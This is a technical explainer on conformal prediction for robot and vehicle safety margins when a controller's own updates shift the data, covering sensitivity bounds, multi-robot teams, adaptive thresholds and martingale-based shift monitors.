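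The study provides little evidence about safety, though, because every method it compared was collision-free, including plain recalibration and one-off calibration. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, and a collision meant coming within 11.5 cm, so even a 1 m margin left plenty of room. The allowance's benefit here was a smaller final margin than that of one-off calibration, which stayed at 1.31 m.

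The researchers set κ to 0.6, which is outside the range covered by the convergence theorem. This matters less here because the margin started far too large and only had to shrink. At this κ, the shrinking factor is 0.75 and the widening factor is 3, but when updates start above the fixed point, widening occurs only if sampling error pushes the margin too low.

Whether 0.6 was a valid bound matters more for coverage. The threshold was 1.31 m at a margin of 8 m and must have been about 1 m once the margin settled at about 1 m, an average change of only 0.04 per metre. That suggests 0.6 was generous but doesn't prove it, because single runs can change more than the threshold does, and the threshold can change faster than average over part of the range.

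The theory also fits this study poorly because the sensitivity bound is for open-loop plans, which fix every control before the run starts. The quadcopter's safety filter chose each control from the current state, so the controls could differ between two runs with the same margin.

The researchers computed a threshold for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. That covers each neighbour at least 90% of the time, but coverage of all five at once could be as low as 50%. Scoring each flight by its largest error over all five neighbours would have guaranteed at least 90% for all five together.

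### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

The paper derives β by comparing two runs step by step, assuming the worst case at each step. A change in the controls moves the car, the car's new position moves the pedestrian, and any difference in the pedestrian's position can grow at the next step. The worst-case difference between the runs grows exponentially with their length.

The car-and-pedestrian simulation is simple enough to work this out. Changing the car's velocity by one unit throughout the run moves it by up to 5 units in 50 steps. As long as the two stay 0.8 apart, moving the car by one unit changes the pedestrian's next position by at most 0.076. A difference of one unit in the pedestrian's own position grows to at most 1.076. Over 50 steps, β is therefore

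5 × (1.076⁵⁰ − 1) ≈ 190

Where the margin constrains the route, widening it by one unit must move the car by at least one unit, which over 5 seconds takes a velocity change of at least 0.2. So κ is at least 0.2 × 190 = 38. The study used the closed form, which widens a margin only if κ is below 1, so it cannot have used this worst-case κ. Its good coverage shows that the simulated pedestrian reacted far less than the worst case allows, but it is not evidence that the theorem applied.

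The paper proves that the other half of κ, the planner's response, is bounded for convex planning problems with a unique, well-behaved solution. But staying outside a circle around a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, so the sudden left-to-right switches described earlier can happen here too. The black-box search handles these switches better than the closed form because it checks the actual new plan. If the plan changes too much, the candidate margin fails the test and the car keeps its old plan.

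Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the worst-case bound overly conservative even for moderately long runs, and suggest estimating the constants from data. The engineer runs the system at a grid of margins and uses the steepest change between any two of them as the estimate. Under some assumptions about the data, this gives a valid bound with a known confidence. The chance that the estimate is wrong adds to δ, the chance that the calibration batch is misleading. But the grid has to include small margins that nobody has certified yet. Running the system at those margins is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a road, and simulated pedestrians may react differently from real ones.

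### Confidence over many updates

The guarantee for each update is calibration-conditional, and both studies used δ = 0.05.

Over the car study's 20 episodes, a union bound adds the failure probabilities to get 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it cannot guarantee that coverage holds at all 20 updates. The expected number of bad updates is still at most one. A bad update does not weaken later guarantees, because the next threshold comes from fresh runs.

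An engineer who wants 95% confidence in all 20 updates can set δ to 0.0025 for each. The price depends on the batch size, because the paper protects against an unlucky batch by raising the target from 1 − α to

1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 1,000 rollouts, going from δ = 0.05 to 0.0025 raises the target from 93.9% to 95.5%. With n = 200, the target is 98.7% at δ = 0.05, so the threshold is the 198th smallest of 200 scores. At δ = 0.0025, the target would be over 100%, which no finite threshold can reach.

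Much of this caution comes from the formula, which is a convenient inequality. For 200 rollouts, the exact binomial calculation gives the 188th score at δ = 0.05 and the 192nd at δ = 0.0025. An engineer could use it without changing the rest of the method.

Collecting fresh data is the larger burden. Twenty episodes of 1,000 rollouts each require 20,000 encounters between a car and a pedestrian, and under the guarantee, the pedestrian may leave the tube in up to one encounter in ten.

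### Margins inside a feedback controller

In a June 2026 follow-up, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applied the method to controllers that react to the current state, with the margin inside a barrier condition like Hsu and Tsukamoto's. The update rule is the same, but the sensitivity constant must also cover the controller's reactions, because a small difference in state leads to a different action, which leads to a larger difference in state.

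This is the paper with the example of a model that has the sign of the action's effect wrong, where a threshold of 1.34 turned a safe system into one that always fails. The sensitivity test would have stopped that deployment. In the example, changing the action by one unit changes the model's error by at least two. Moving from the calibration controller, which always applies −0.3, to one with margin r changes the action by r + 0.3 at the edge of the safe set. The new margin would have to satisfy

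r ≥ 1.34 + 2(r + 0.3)

and no positive r does. The engineer would learn that no margin can be certified, which is the right answer for this model.

In the main test, a simulated vehicle crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles. Near each obstacle, its true motion turns away from the commanded direction by up to 32°, an effect the model leaves out. The researchers used 200 calibration runs per episode, 500 evaluation runs, a 90% coverage target and κ = 0.3. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within roughly two episodes, and coverage reached 99.8%. Coverage was 87.2% with plain recalibration and 66.8% with one-off calibration.

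Coverage exceeds 90% mostly because the batch is small. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, the threshold is again the 198th score, which covers about 98.5% on average even without an update. None of the methods hit an obstacle, so this test also shows differences in their coverage but not in their safety.

One-off calibration did well in a second test, on an inverted pendulum that Hsu and Tsukamoto had used to demonstrate it. A controller with no margin failed to stabilise the pendulum. Whether the update allowance is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the margin changes the errors, and here it changed them little.

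The maze has the same gap between theory and practice as the car study. The vehicle's basic controller sets its velocity to 0.6 times the distance to the goal, and a run lasts 12 seconds. With just that gain and the mildest obstacle's 10° turn, the paper's formula gives a κ of more than 200, compared with 0.3 in the test. The formula is so conservative because it assumes that differences between two runs always grow, whereas a controller that pulls every run towards the same goal shrinks most of these differences.

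### Teams of robots

Daniel Cherenson and Dimitra Panagou extend the method to teams of robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. Robots of the same class, such as ground vehicles or drones, share a margin. The margins can be built into controllers or into the algorithms that robots use to combine their measurements.

Errors within a team depend on each other, so a whole mission counts as one data point for each class. The user decides how many robots in a class may exceed their margin. If one robot in a class of five may do so, the mission's score is the second-largest of the five robots' scores. The robots compute these scores and the thresholds by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and a final check ensures that stopping the computation early can make a threshold too large but never too small.

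Changing one class's margin can affect every other robot, so the new margins must be tested together. Each class's margin must be at least its fresh threshold plus a class-specific κ times the overall change in the margins. If no set of margins passes, the team returns to its starting margins, which Cherenson and Panagou assume to be valid at every iteration.

They tested the method in three simulated missions with 90% targets. Where a cell lists two sensitivity or coverage values, the second is for heavy-lift drones in the first mission and for drones in the other two.

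| | Carrying a load | Flying and driving in formation | Tracking a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per mission | 3 light-lift and 3 heavy-lift drones | 3 ground vehicles, 3 drones | 5 ground vehicles, 5 drones |
| Robots that must stay within their margin | all | 2 ground vehicles, all drones | 4 in each class |
| Missions per update | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Updates | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity κ | 0.106 and 0.324 | 9.4 and 10.3 | 1.6 and 11.6 |
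| Coverage | 99.9% and 96.1% | above 90% for both | above 90% for both |

Cherenson and Panagou derive a sensitivity only for the load-carrying mission, in which the drones divide the required force among themselves through five rounds of messages every tenth of a second. The margin bounds the gap between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. To derive the sensitivity, they compare two missions with identical random conditions but different margins, and bound how much each drone's force and position can differ between them at every step.

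The result stays small because the force-sharing starts afresh at each step and the drones' position control damps out disturbances, so differences do not build up. In simulated pairs of missions, every measured sensitivity was below the derived bound. This is the best evidence in the three papers that the constant can be both provable and small enough to use, although it relies on knowing the control gains and the limits on the force errors.

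Both classes started that mission with a margin of 1.5 newtons. The light-lift margin fell to 0.16, but the heavy-lift margin only fell to 1.48, so its starting value was already nearly right. The largest position error in a mission averaged 7.7 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for a team that used no margins, but the typical error was slightly higher.

For the other two missions, the researchers chose the sensitivities themselves. The coverage guarantee therefore holds only if those choices were large enough, which the simulations can't establish. Sensitivities above 1 also prevent an update from increasing any margin, so if a new threshold exceeds the current margin, the whole team returns to its starting margins. With κ = 10.3, a margin can shrink by at most 9% per update.

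The comparisons do show that the allowance matters. In the formation mission, setting κ to zero pushed coverage below the target after the first update, and more robots hit obstacles. In the tracking mission, the same change made coverage fall short occasionally. Fixed margins did much worse in both missions. Cherenson and Panagou also tested letting each robot update its own margin by the single-system method, ignoring changes in its teammates' margins. Coverage then dropped below 90% after the fifth update for the drones in formation and dipped briefly for the ground vehicles in the tracking mission.

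They pick the threshold by the exact binomial calculation, which for 300 missions and δ = 0.1 gives the 278th score. But over ten updates, the failure probabilities of 0.1 again add up to 1, so there is no joint guarantee over the series. They list guarantees that hold across updates as future work. Mission coverage is also weaker for a single robot. If one of five robots is allowed to exceed its margin, 90% mission coverage guarantees only 0.9 × 4/5, or 72%, coverage for a randomly chosen robot.

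## What can be guaranteed when the shift is unknown?

An engineer who knows neither the likelihood ratio nor a sensitivity constant can still get a guarantee, but a weaker or more cautious one. It might depend on an assumed limit on the shift, use a margin wide enough for the worst state the vehicle could reach, or hold only on average over a long run.

### A limit on the total variation distance

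The two-region vehicle's new controller moves 40% of steps from A to B, so the total variation distance between the two controllers' laws is 0.4. Switching from the behaviour controller to the deployed one can therefore lower the probability of any event by at most 40 percentage points. The threshold of 0.964 covers 90% of errors under the behaviour controller, so it must cover at least 50% under the deployed one, and it actually covers 64.3%.

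*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that assumes nothing about the joint distribution of the data. The bound depends on how far the distribution of the whole sequence moves when the new data point is swapped with a calibration point, averaged over the calibration points. For independent points, a swap moves it by at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two points' distributions. Here that is 0.64, so this bound guarantees only 26% coverage. It is looser than the simple argument because a swap changes two entries instead of one.

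Barber and colleagues stress that comparing scores can give a much better bound than comparing raw data. The vehicle's two score distributions are only 0.267 apart, so the simple argument guarantees 63.3% coverage, one percentage point below the actual coverage.

Raising the threshold can't restore the 90% guarantee at a distance of 0.4. The engineer would have to calibrate at 90% plus 40%, which is more than 100%. A law at that distance could put 40% of its probability on errors larger than any in the recordings, so no threshold taken from the recordings guarantees more than 60%. Raising the threshold works only for distances below α. At a distance of 0.05, the engineer would calibrate at 95%, which gives a threshold of 1.5.

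The engineer also has to know the distance, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical to estimate without the two densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between score distributions, as Pournaderi did for estimated weights. For this vehicle's scores, that distance is also 0.267, so 90% coverage still cannot be guaranteed.

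If the new controller is already running, the engineer can give older data less weight. Suppose each rollout counts 1% less than the one after it, and the controller changed k rollouts ago. For independent rollouts, Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls short of its target by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 rollouts and about 5 after 300. Discarding the old rollouts would avoid this loss, but it requires knowing when the controller changed. On Australian electricity records, weighting recent data more heavily raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a 90% target.

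### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Suppose instead that no state-action pair is more than five times as likely under the deployed controller as under the behaviour controller. Then no event, including a miss, is more than five times as likely. A threshold that misses on 2% of behaviour steps misses on at most 10% of deployed steps, so the engineer can calibrate at α/5.

For the two-region vehicle, the 98% threshold of 2.4 is exactly right because every error above 2.4 happens in B, where the ratio really is 5. If some of those errors happened where the ratio was lower, the threshold would be too cautious. A finite 98% threshold requires at least 49 scores.

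The cap gives a much tighter guarantee than the distance because it confines the controller to places the behaviour controller visited and limits how much more often it can go there. A controller at distance 0.4, by contrast, might spend 40% of its time where nobody has collected data. Barber and colleagues make a related point about very low target miss rates. If α is 1%, a distance of 0.05 allows the miss rate to rise to 6%, but a cap of 1.5 allows only 1.5%.

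Sometimes the recordings limit how large the shift can be. The behaviour controller spent 10% of its steps in B, so no controller can be there more than ten times as often. If the error depends only on the region, calibrating at α/10 is enough for every controller. The resulting threshold of 2.7 covers 90% of errors even if the vehicle never leaves B.

With continuous states there is usually no such ceiling, and the cap in Conformal Policy Control applies only to the action probabilities.

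Both kinds of bound remain valid under feedback if the limit on the shift holds for every controller that the calibration data could have produced. The inequality then holds for each calibration set, and therefore on average over them.

### A limit on how far errors move

A third kind of limit is on how much the errors can change in size. Suppose the engineer can pair every error under the deployed controller with an equally likely one under the behaviour controller, so that no pair differs by more than ε. Then adding ε to the old threshold preserves coverage. The smallest such ε is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the score distributions. The sensitivity margins in the previous section work the same way, with an ε that depends on the size of the update.

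For the two-region vehicle, the two controllers' errors differ most at the 93.3rd percentile, where the error is 1 under the behaviour controller and 2.6 under the deployed one. So ε is 1.6, and the threshold is 0.964 + 1.6, or about 2.56, which covers 92.7% of errors, a little more than necessary. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines this idea with total variation. It allows a share ρ of the errors to move arbitrarily far and the rest to move by at most ε. The engineer raises the coverage target by ρ and then adds ε to the resulting threshold.

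In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) put such margins into a vehicle's planner. They acknowledge that nobody can know the distance without prior knowledge, and estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions. To keep the distance small, they train a generative model to produce prediction errors for the traffic conditions the vehicle currently observes, and calibrate on those errors. In a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, the enlarged margins kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten shifted environments, including five that were not in the generative model's training data. Margins from one fixed data set led to frequent collisions when the vehicle followed its first plan to the end. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even where coverage was poor.

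They changed the obstacles' speeds and goals by hand, though, and leave to future work the shifts that arise because others react to the vehicle's plan. Estimating the distance for those shifts would require runs under the new controller, which is also the problem with estimated weights.

### A threshold for each region

If each labelled region has its own threshold, we don't need to know how much the mix of regions will change. For the two-region vehicle, thresholds of 0.9 in A and 2.7 in B give 90% coverage for any mix.

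*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* tests a simulated robot in corridors with slippery patches that its dynamics model does not account for. With a 90% target, a single threshold covered 100% of transitions on normal ground but only 62% to 72% on the slippery patches. When a decision tree grouped transitions by speed, action and camera view, and each group had its own threshold, coverage was 91% to 94% on the slippery patches and about 91% elsewhere. The calibration data came from other maps with similar surfaces.

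Error distributions are rarely uniform across a real region, so a new controller can also change the errors by changing where the vehicle goes within it. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their planner for a car among pedestrians, which plans ten steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. They assume that the error distribution changes by at most L in total variation per unit of distance between two inputs in the same region. In a region of diameter Δ, the calibration and deployment error distributions then differ by at most LΔ, and calibrating at level 1 − α + LΔ restores coverage.

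This is the same repair as for total variation, and it works for the same reason, provided LΔ is below α. With their α of 15% and a hypothetical L of 0.05 per m/s of speed, a region 1 m/s wide needs calibration at 90%, and a region 3 m/s wide has no valid finite threshold. Narrower regions need a smaller allowance, but each contains less data.

In their simulation, with 200,000 calibration samples, the collision rate fell from about 3.5% without the allowance to 0.3% as they raised L. Coarser regions led to more collisions, because calm low-speed encounters diluted the large errors at high speed. Wider margins helped, but they tried a range of values for L without establishing the true one, so it is unclear whether the theorem's condition held. They acknowledge that the condition is least plausible where a pedestrian switches abruptly from waiting to crossing.

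Region thresholds are still subject to the selection effect described earlier, in which the vehicle enters B mainly when B's threshold happens to be too low. The calibration-conditional version prevents this, because a threshold that actually covers 90% of errors in B does so for any controller. For 95% confidence, this version needs at least 29 scores from B, which requires about 290 scores in the whole log.

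### The worst error anywhere

An engineer can also choose a score that no controller can change. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a walking robot that has to cross a room full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs it detects, and the planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. The network's mistakes depend on where the robot is standing, which depends on how the planner responds to the boxes.

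Dixit and colleagues score each calibration room by the smallest amount the boxes must grow to contain every chair, seen from every position in the room. A new room's score is fixed before the robot enters, and the robot's route cannot change it. The exchangeable data points are now rooms instead of transitions, so the ordinary conformal threshold is valid for any planner, including one that uses the threshold. The guarantee still assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

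This guarantee requires a much larger margin. With an 85% target and calibration on about 400 rooms, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m when averaging over positions as well as rooms.

The robot recovers some of the lost space as it moves. It treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has placed a box there. In a room that the threshold covers, each view's boxes contain all the chairs, so the overlap of those boxes does too. The forbidden area can therefore shrink without weakening the guarantee.

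In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never collided, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with smaller margins. A physical robot, tested with 30 arrangements of chairs, was safe in 90% of trials, but with the 0.02 m margin it hit a chair in half the trials. The margins came from simulated rooms, so the theorem covers the physical trials only to the extent that the simulation was representative of them.

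No one can check every position in a room, so the researchers used a fixed set of sample positions that the planner could also use. This is harder for a learned dynamics model, because the score would be the largest error over all states and actions. Measuring it would mean trying every manoeuvre in every state, including manoeuvres that no sensible controller would choose. Natraj and colleagues could run only ten plans per problem, even when they limited themselves to plausible ones. On the two-region vehicle, the margin would be close to 3 on any road with a long stretch of B, even for a controller that avoids B and needs a margin of only 0.9.

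The guarantee also requires the chairs to stay where they are. If a pedestrian reacts to the robot, this kind of score can't be observed, because each encounter shows only the reaction to one plan. A simulator can replay the encounter with every plan, but then the guarantee applies to simulated pedestrians.

### Adjusting the threshold after each hit or miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift at all. Their method corrects the threshold while the system runs. At step t, the threshold is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the recorded scores, where αₜ starts at the target miss rate α. Once the outcome is known, the update is

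αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. If αₜ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite. If it rises above 1, the prediction set becomes empty.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / γ

The right-hand side stays small because αₜ cannot wander far. Below 0, the infinite threshold guarantees a hit, which pushes αₜ back up. Above 1, the empty set guarantees a miss, which pushes it back down. So αₜ always lies between −γ and 1 + γ, and

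|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so there are between 81 and 119 misses. The same equation gives a tighter upper limit on misses, which is the limit that matters for safety. Starting from 0.1, αₜ can fall by at most 0.15 before it reaches −0.05, so there can be at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 misses above the target of 100, or 103 in total.

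This derivation uses no probability and holds for every sequence of hits and misses, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the thresholds. A controller that reacts to its own threshold produces one of these sequences, so feedback cannot break the bound.

The method does need to know whether each prediction was a hit. It can check a one-step prediction at the next step, but it has to wait ten steps to check a ten-step forecast, and that delay can add as many as ten misses to the total. Sometimes it cannot check directly at all. Hsu and Tsukamoto's score, for example, is the error in a rate of change, which sensors do not measure. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) deals with this problem by using a score that the system can compute online, which combines the model's error with outside disturbances.

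### Infinite thresholds on a moving vehicle

When the two-region vehicle switches to its new controller, αₜ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.02, because the right threshold of 2.4 is the 98th percentile of the old scores. By the equation above, αₜ falls that far only after 0.08/γ extra misses. That is about two extra misses with γ = 0.05, and 16 with γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments.

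With the larger step size, one more miss takes αₜ from 0.02 to −0.025, and the threshold is then infinite for the next five steps. If a new coin toss chose the region at every step, the threshold would be infinite about one step in five. Whenever it is infinite, a shield could not certify any action and would have to fall back on something like braking.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) caps its safety filter's radius at a fixed value, computed beforehand from whole trajectories, to keep the filter usable. However, the method counts a miss only when the error exceeds the adaptive threshold, so when that threshold is above the cap, the long-run bound doesn't apply to the smaller radius the filter uses.

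Updating the threshold itself instead of αₜ also avoids infinite thresholds. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, raise the threshold by η(1 − α) after a miss and lower it by ηα after a hit. If no error can exceed B, the miss rate over any window of W steps is at most α + (B + η)/(ηW). For the two-region vehicle, with B = 3 and η = 0.3, any window has at most 11 misses more than αW, and the threshold never exceeds 3.3.

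### Misses where they do most harm

A guarantee on long-run average coverage does not guarantee coverage at any particular moment. Suppose the vehicle enters B on every tenth step, and the prediction set misses every time it does but never misses in A. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, and the nine hits that follow together raise it by 0.045, so αₜ returns to its starting value. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, even though coverage in B is zero.

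Longer visits start with a burst of misses. After a long stretch in A, the threshold settles near 0.9, which covers only 30% of errors in B. Once the vehicle crosses into B, it typically takes three misses to raise the threshold above 2. If B is a gravel road beside a drop, the vehicle's margin is too small just as it arrives. A crash ends the run, so later hits cannot make up for it.

If the regions were labelled, the engineer could run a separate αₜ in each. The derivation would then apply to each region's steps separately, so the number of misses in B could exceed 10% of its visits by at most three. But those misses could still occur on the first visits to B.

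Wang and colleagues compared their region thresholds with an adaptive planner that Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues published in 2023. Because the adaptive planner learns from errors after they happen, its margins did not change in the first ten steps, and later they lagged behind sudden changes in the pedestrians' behaviour. The car crossed safely in 92.5% to 97% of runs with the adaptive planner, depending on the number of pedestrians, and in at least 99.5% with the region thresholds. With a second model of the car's dynamics, both methods were safe in every run, but the car with region thresholds drove 24% to 31% faster with one or five pedestrians and 22% faster with nine. The comparison may understate the older method's performance, because that method is designed for convex planning problems and had to run on a general-purpose solver.

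### From misses to unsafe decisions

A missed prediction is harmless if nothing is nearby, so an engineer may care more about collisions. Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same kind of update to the loss from the system's decisions. The earlier derivation doesn't fully carry over, because it relies on the fact that an infinite threshold can't miss, and no controller setting automatically prevents collisions.

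The replacement assumption is that the controller is eventually safe. In Huang and colleagues' version for prediction errors, there must be some level such that, if the controller keeps the threshold above it for long enough, the miss rate falls below the target. A car might satisfy this by slowing down, since slow traffic is easier to predict.

They tested the idea in a highway simulator, with one policy trained for speed and another trained only to avoid collisions. The car switched to the cautious policy when the predicted distance to other vehicles, minus an adaptive margin, became too small. The training data covered speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, and the test allowed speeds up to 40 m/s. The fast policy lasted 19.4 seconds on average before a collision or the 40-second limit. The switching policy lasted 37.8 seconds, but its average speed was 24 m/s, compared with 35 m/s for the fast policy.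 Policies trained to use the margin as an input did worse than the simple switch.

Huang and colleagues say that the switching policy is eventually safe by design, but its safety depends on the cautious policy. Here the cautious policy could not drive slower than 20 m/s, and some runs still ended in a collision. The earlier model that gets the sign of the action's effect wrong violates the assumption completely, because its errors always remain larger than its margin.

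## Can a monitor tell a shift made by the controller from a change in the dynamics?

A monitor that only counts misses cannot tell a shift made by the controller from a change in the dynamics. Comparing each error with past errors from similar states and actions can separate them, as long as the vehicle still visits the places where the dynamics might have changed.

Suppose a shield treats frequent misses as a sign that its model no longer matches the dynamics. When the two-region vehicle switches to its new controller, the miss rate rises from 10% to about 36%, and the shield raises an alarm within a few dozen steps. The dynamics have not changed, so this diagnosis is false, but the threshold of 0.964 is no longer valid. An engineer who misreads the alarm might look for a physical fault, such as a worn tyre.

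The controller can change without anyone redesigning it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the dynamics from cases where lower numerical precision or different hardware alters which actions a controller picks.

### Changes that stay hidden

The opposite mistake is to miss a real change in the dynamics. Suppose region B freezes over, and the model's errors there become uniform between 0 and 6 instead of between 0 and 3. A controller that never enters B keeps its 3.6% miss rate. For a controller that spends 1% of its steps there, the rate rises only from 4.2% to 4.4%. Missing the change does no harm until an update sends the controller through B.

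A shift made by the controller and a change in the dynamics can also cancel out. If tyre wear makes errors in A 7% larger, the controller that avoids B misses on 10% of its steps, the same rate as in the calibration data.

The same problem arises in bandits, learning tasks where a program repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) points out that a standard learner tries apparently poor options too rarely to detect changes in them quickly. Its method spreads some of the choices evenly over all the options. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) also finds such forced exploration necessary for most good learners.

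For the vehicle, forced exploration means driving into B on purpose. Half of the errors on ice exceed 3, and no calibration error did, so five visits have a 97% chance of revealing the change. At one visit per hundred steps, five visits take about 500 steps. If driving into B is too risky for the vehicle alone, the engineer could send a test driver.

Feedback can hide a change even in places the vehicle visits often. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detectors on a helicopter, notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault and makes it harder to detect. A car's position may look normal in a crosswind because the controller steers into the wind. The one-step prediction error is better evidence than position here, because the model takes the steering angle as an input.

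Normal operation sometimes doesn't produce enough evidence to identify the correct model. In an example in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024), a feedback controller made it impossible to reliably tell which of several models was correct. Adding a small test signal to the controller's input identified the correct model after 400 steps, while the system still roughly followed its target.

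### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running test of whether new scores are still exchangeable with old ones. Vovk and colleagues introduced it in 2003. It works like a series of bets:

1. For each new score, compute a p-value. This is the share of all scores that are larger than the new one, plus a random fraction of the new score's own share. Under exchangeability, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
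2. Before seeing the p-value, choose a bet, which is a payout for every possible p-value that averages exactly 1 over the interval. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the payout 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 pays 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 pays 0.6.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by each payout.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a chosen level c, such as 100.

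Under exchangeability, the bettor's expected wealth after the next bet equals their current wealth, so the wealth is a martingale. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) proves this in one line, using the fact that the earlier payouts are fixed and the next one averages 1. A bettor who stops on reaching c therefore has an average wealth of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If the monitor raises an alarm at c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every step would eventually give a false alarm.

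The guarantee limits false alarms only while the errors are exchangeable, and a new controller breaks exchangeability. Errors above 1 make up one in 15 errors under the behaviour controller, so with a very large calibration set their p-values are below 1/15. Under the deployed controller, they make up one in three. A bettor who always uses ε = −1 then reaches a wealth of 100 after about 60 independent steps, although the dynamics have not changed.

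The alarm also goes off when the controller becomes safer. *Testing randomness* (2019) explains that a bettor can profit from any departure from uniform p-values, including an excess of high ones. If the vehicle never enters B, the p-values average 0.53 instead of 0.5. Betting with ε = 0.45 then raises the wealth to 100 after about 600 steps, even though coverage has risen to 96.4%.

Feeding the martingale successive steps of one run causes another kind of false alarm. In the earlier crossing example, an error above 1 means the vehicle is in B, where it stays for the next step 55% of the time. The chance of another error above 1 at that step is therefore 37%, compared with 7% on average. Betting on such streaks can make the martingale grow even if nobody has changed the controller. Taking one random step from each rollout, or scoring whole rollouts, again avoids the problem.

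### Which old scores to compare with

If the monitor adds each new score to the comparison set, the scores from after a change soon make up much of that set and no longer stand out. A fixed calibration set avoids this, but an unlucky one biases every later p-value in the same direction. With 99 calibration scores, the average p-value is typically off by about 0.03. A bettor who exploits that bias could reach a wealth of 100 in roughly 900 steps even when there is no shift.

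*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a 2026 method by Shaer and colleagues that subtracts a correction from every bet, large enough to cover the possible bias. With the simplest version of the correction, 99 calibration scores and 95% confidence, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.137 for the monitor to detect a shift. The deployed controller's p-values average 0.37, so even its large shift would usually be too small to detect. With 1,000 scores, the required difference falls to 0.043.

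*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the charge by using exact odds, which make the bets fair. The 99 calibration scores divide the line into 100 gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If five of the first 100 new scores fall into the top gap, they suggest that the gap is wide, so the probability that the next score falls there too is (5 + 1)/(100 + 100), or 3%.

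Late shifts are also hard to detect, because losing bets during a long quiet period use up the wealth. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times, so some of it is still untouched when the shift comes. In tests on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, when shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet samples, their method detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also restarts the bets from every past time.

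### Weighted martingales

*WATCH* removes the effect of the new controller by using the likelihood-ratio weights from weighted conformal prediction. Each calibration score counts toward the p-value in proportion to its weight. If the weights are correct and the transition law has not changed, the p-values are uniform again, so the bettor cannot expect to profit just because the vehicle spends half its steps in B.

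If rain then stretches the range of B's errors from 0–3 to 0–4, the weighted p-values become too low, and the best constant bet of the form above reaches a wealth of 100 in roughly 500 steps.

But wrong weights also set off the alarm. If the engineer believes the vehicle spends 25% of its steps in B when it actually spends 50%, the wealth can reach 100 in about 130 steps on a dry road. Prinster and colleagues saw this in a simulation where their classifier was too simple to separate old inputs from new ones. The method also lowers the p-value when a prediction set is infinite, so that a lack of relevant calibration data sets off the alarm.

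A second, unweighted martingale on the inputs alone helps narrow down the cause. It also determines when the method starts to estimate weights. If only the input martingale grows, the inputs have shifted and the weights have corrected for it. If only the weighted martingale grows, the distribution of outcomes given inputs has probably changed. If both grow, the likely cause is an input shift too large for the weights to correct.

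They tested the method on three tabular datasets (medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors) and on corrupted images of digits and everyday objects. In the medical data, they shifted the mix towards younger, better-educated patients, which raised the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On images with mild corruption, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one.

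To test detection, they changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes. These are the average delays over 200 repetitions, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The last column is for an older method that bets directly on the miss rate:

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Betting on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
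| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting therefore barely slowed detection. Both martingales were at least three times as fast as betting on misses, probably because p-values, unlike miss counts, record how large an error was.

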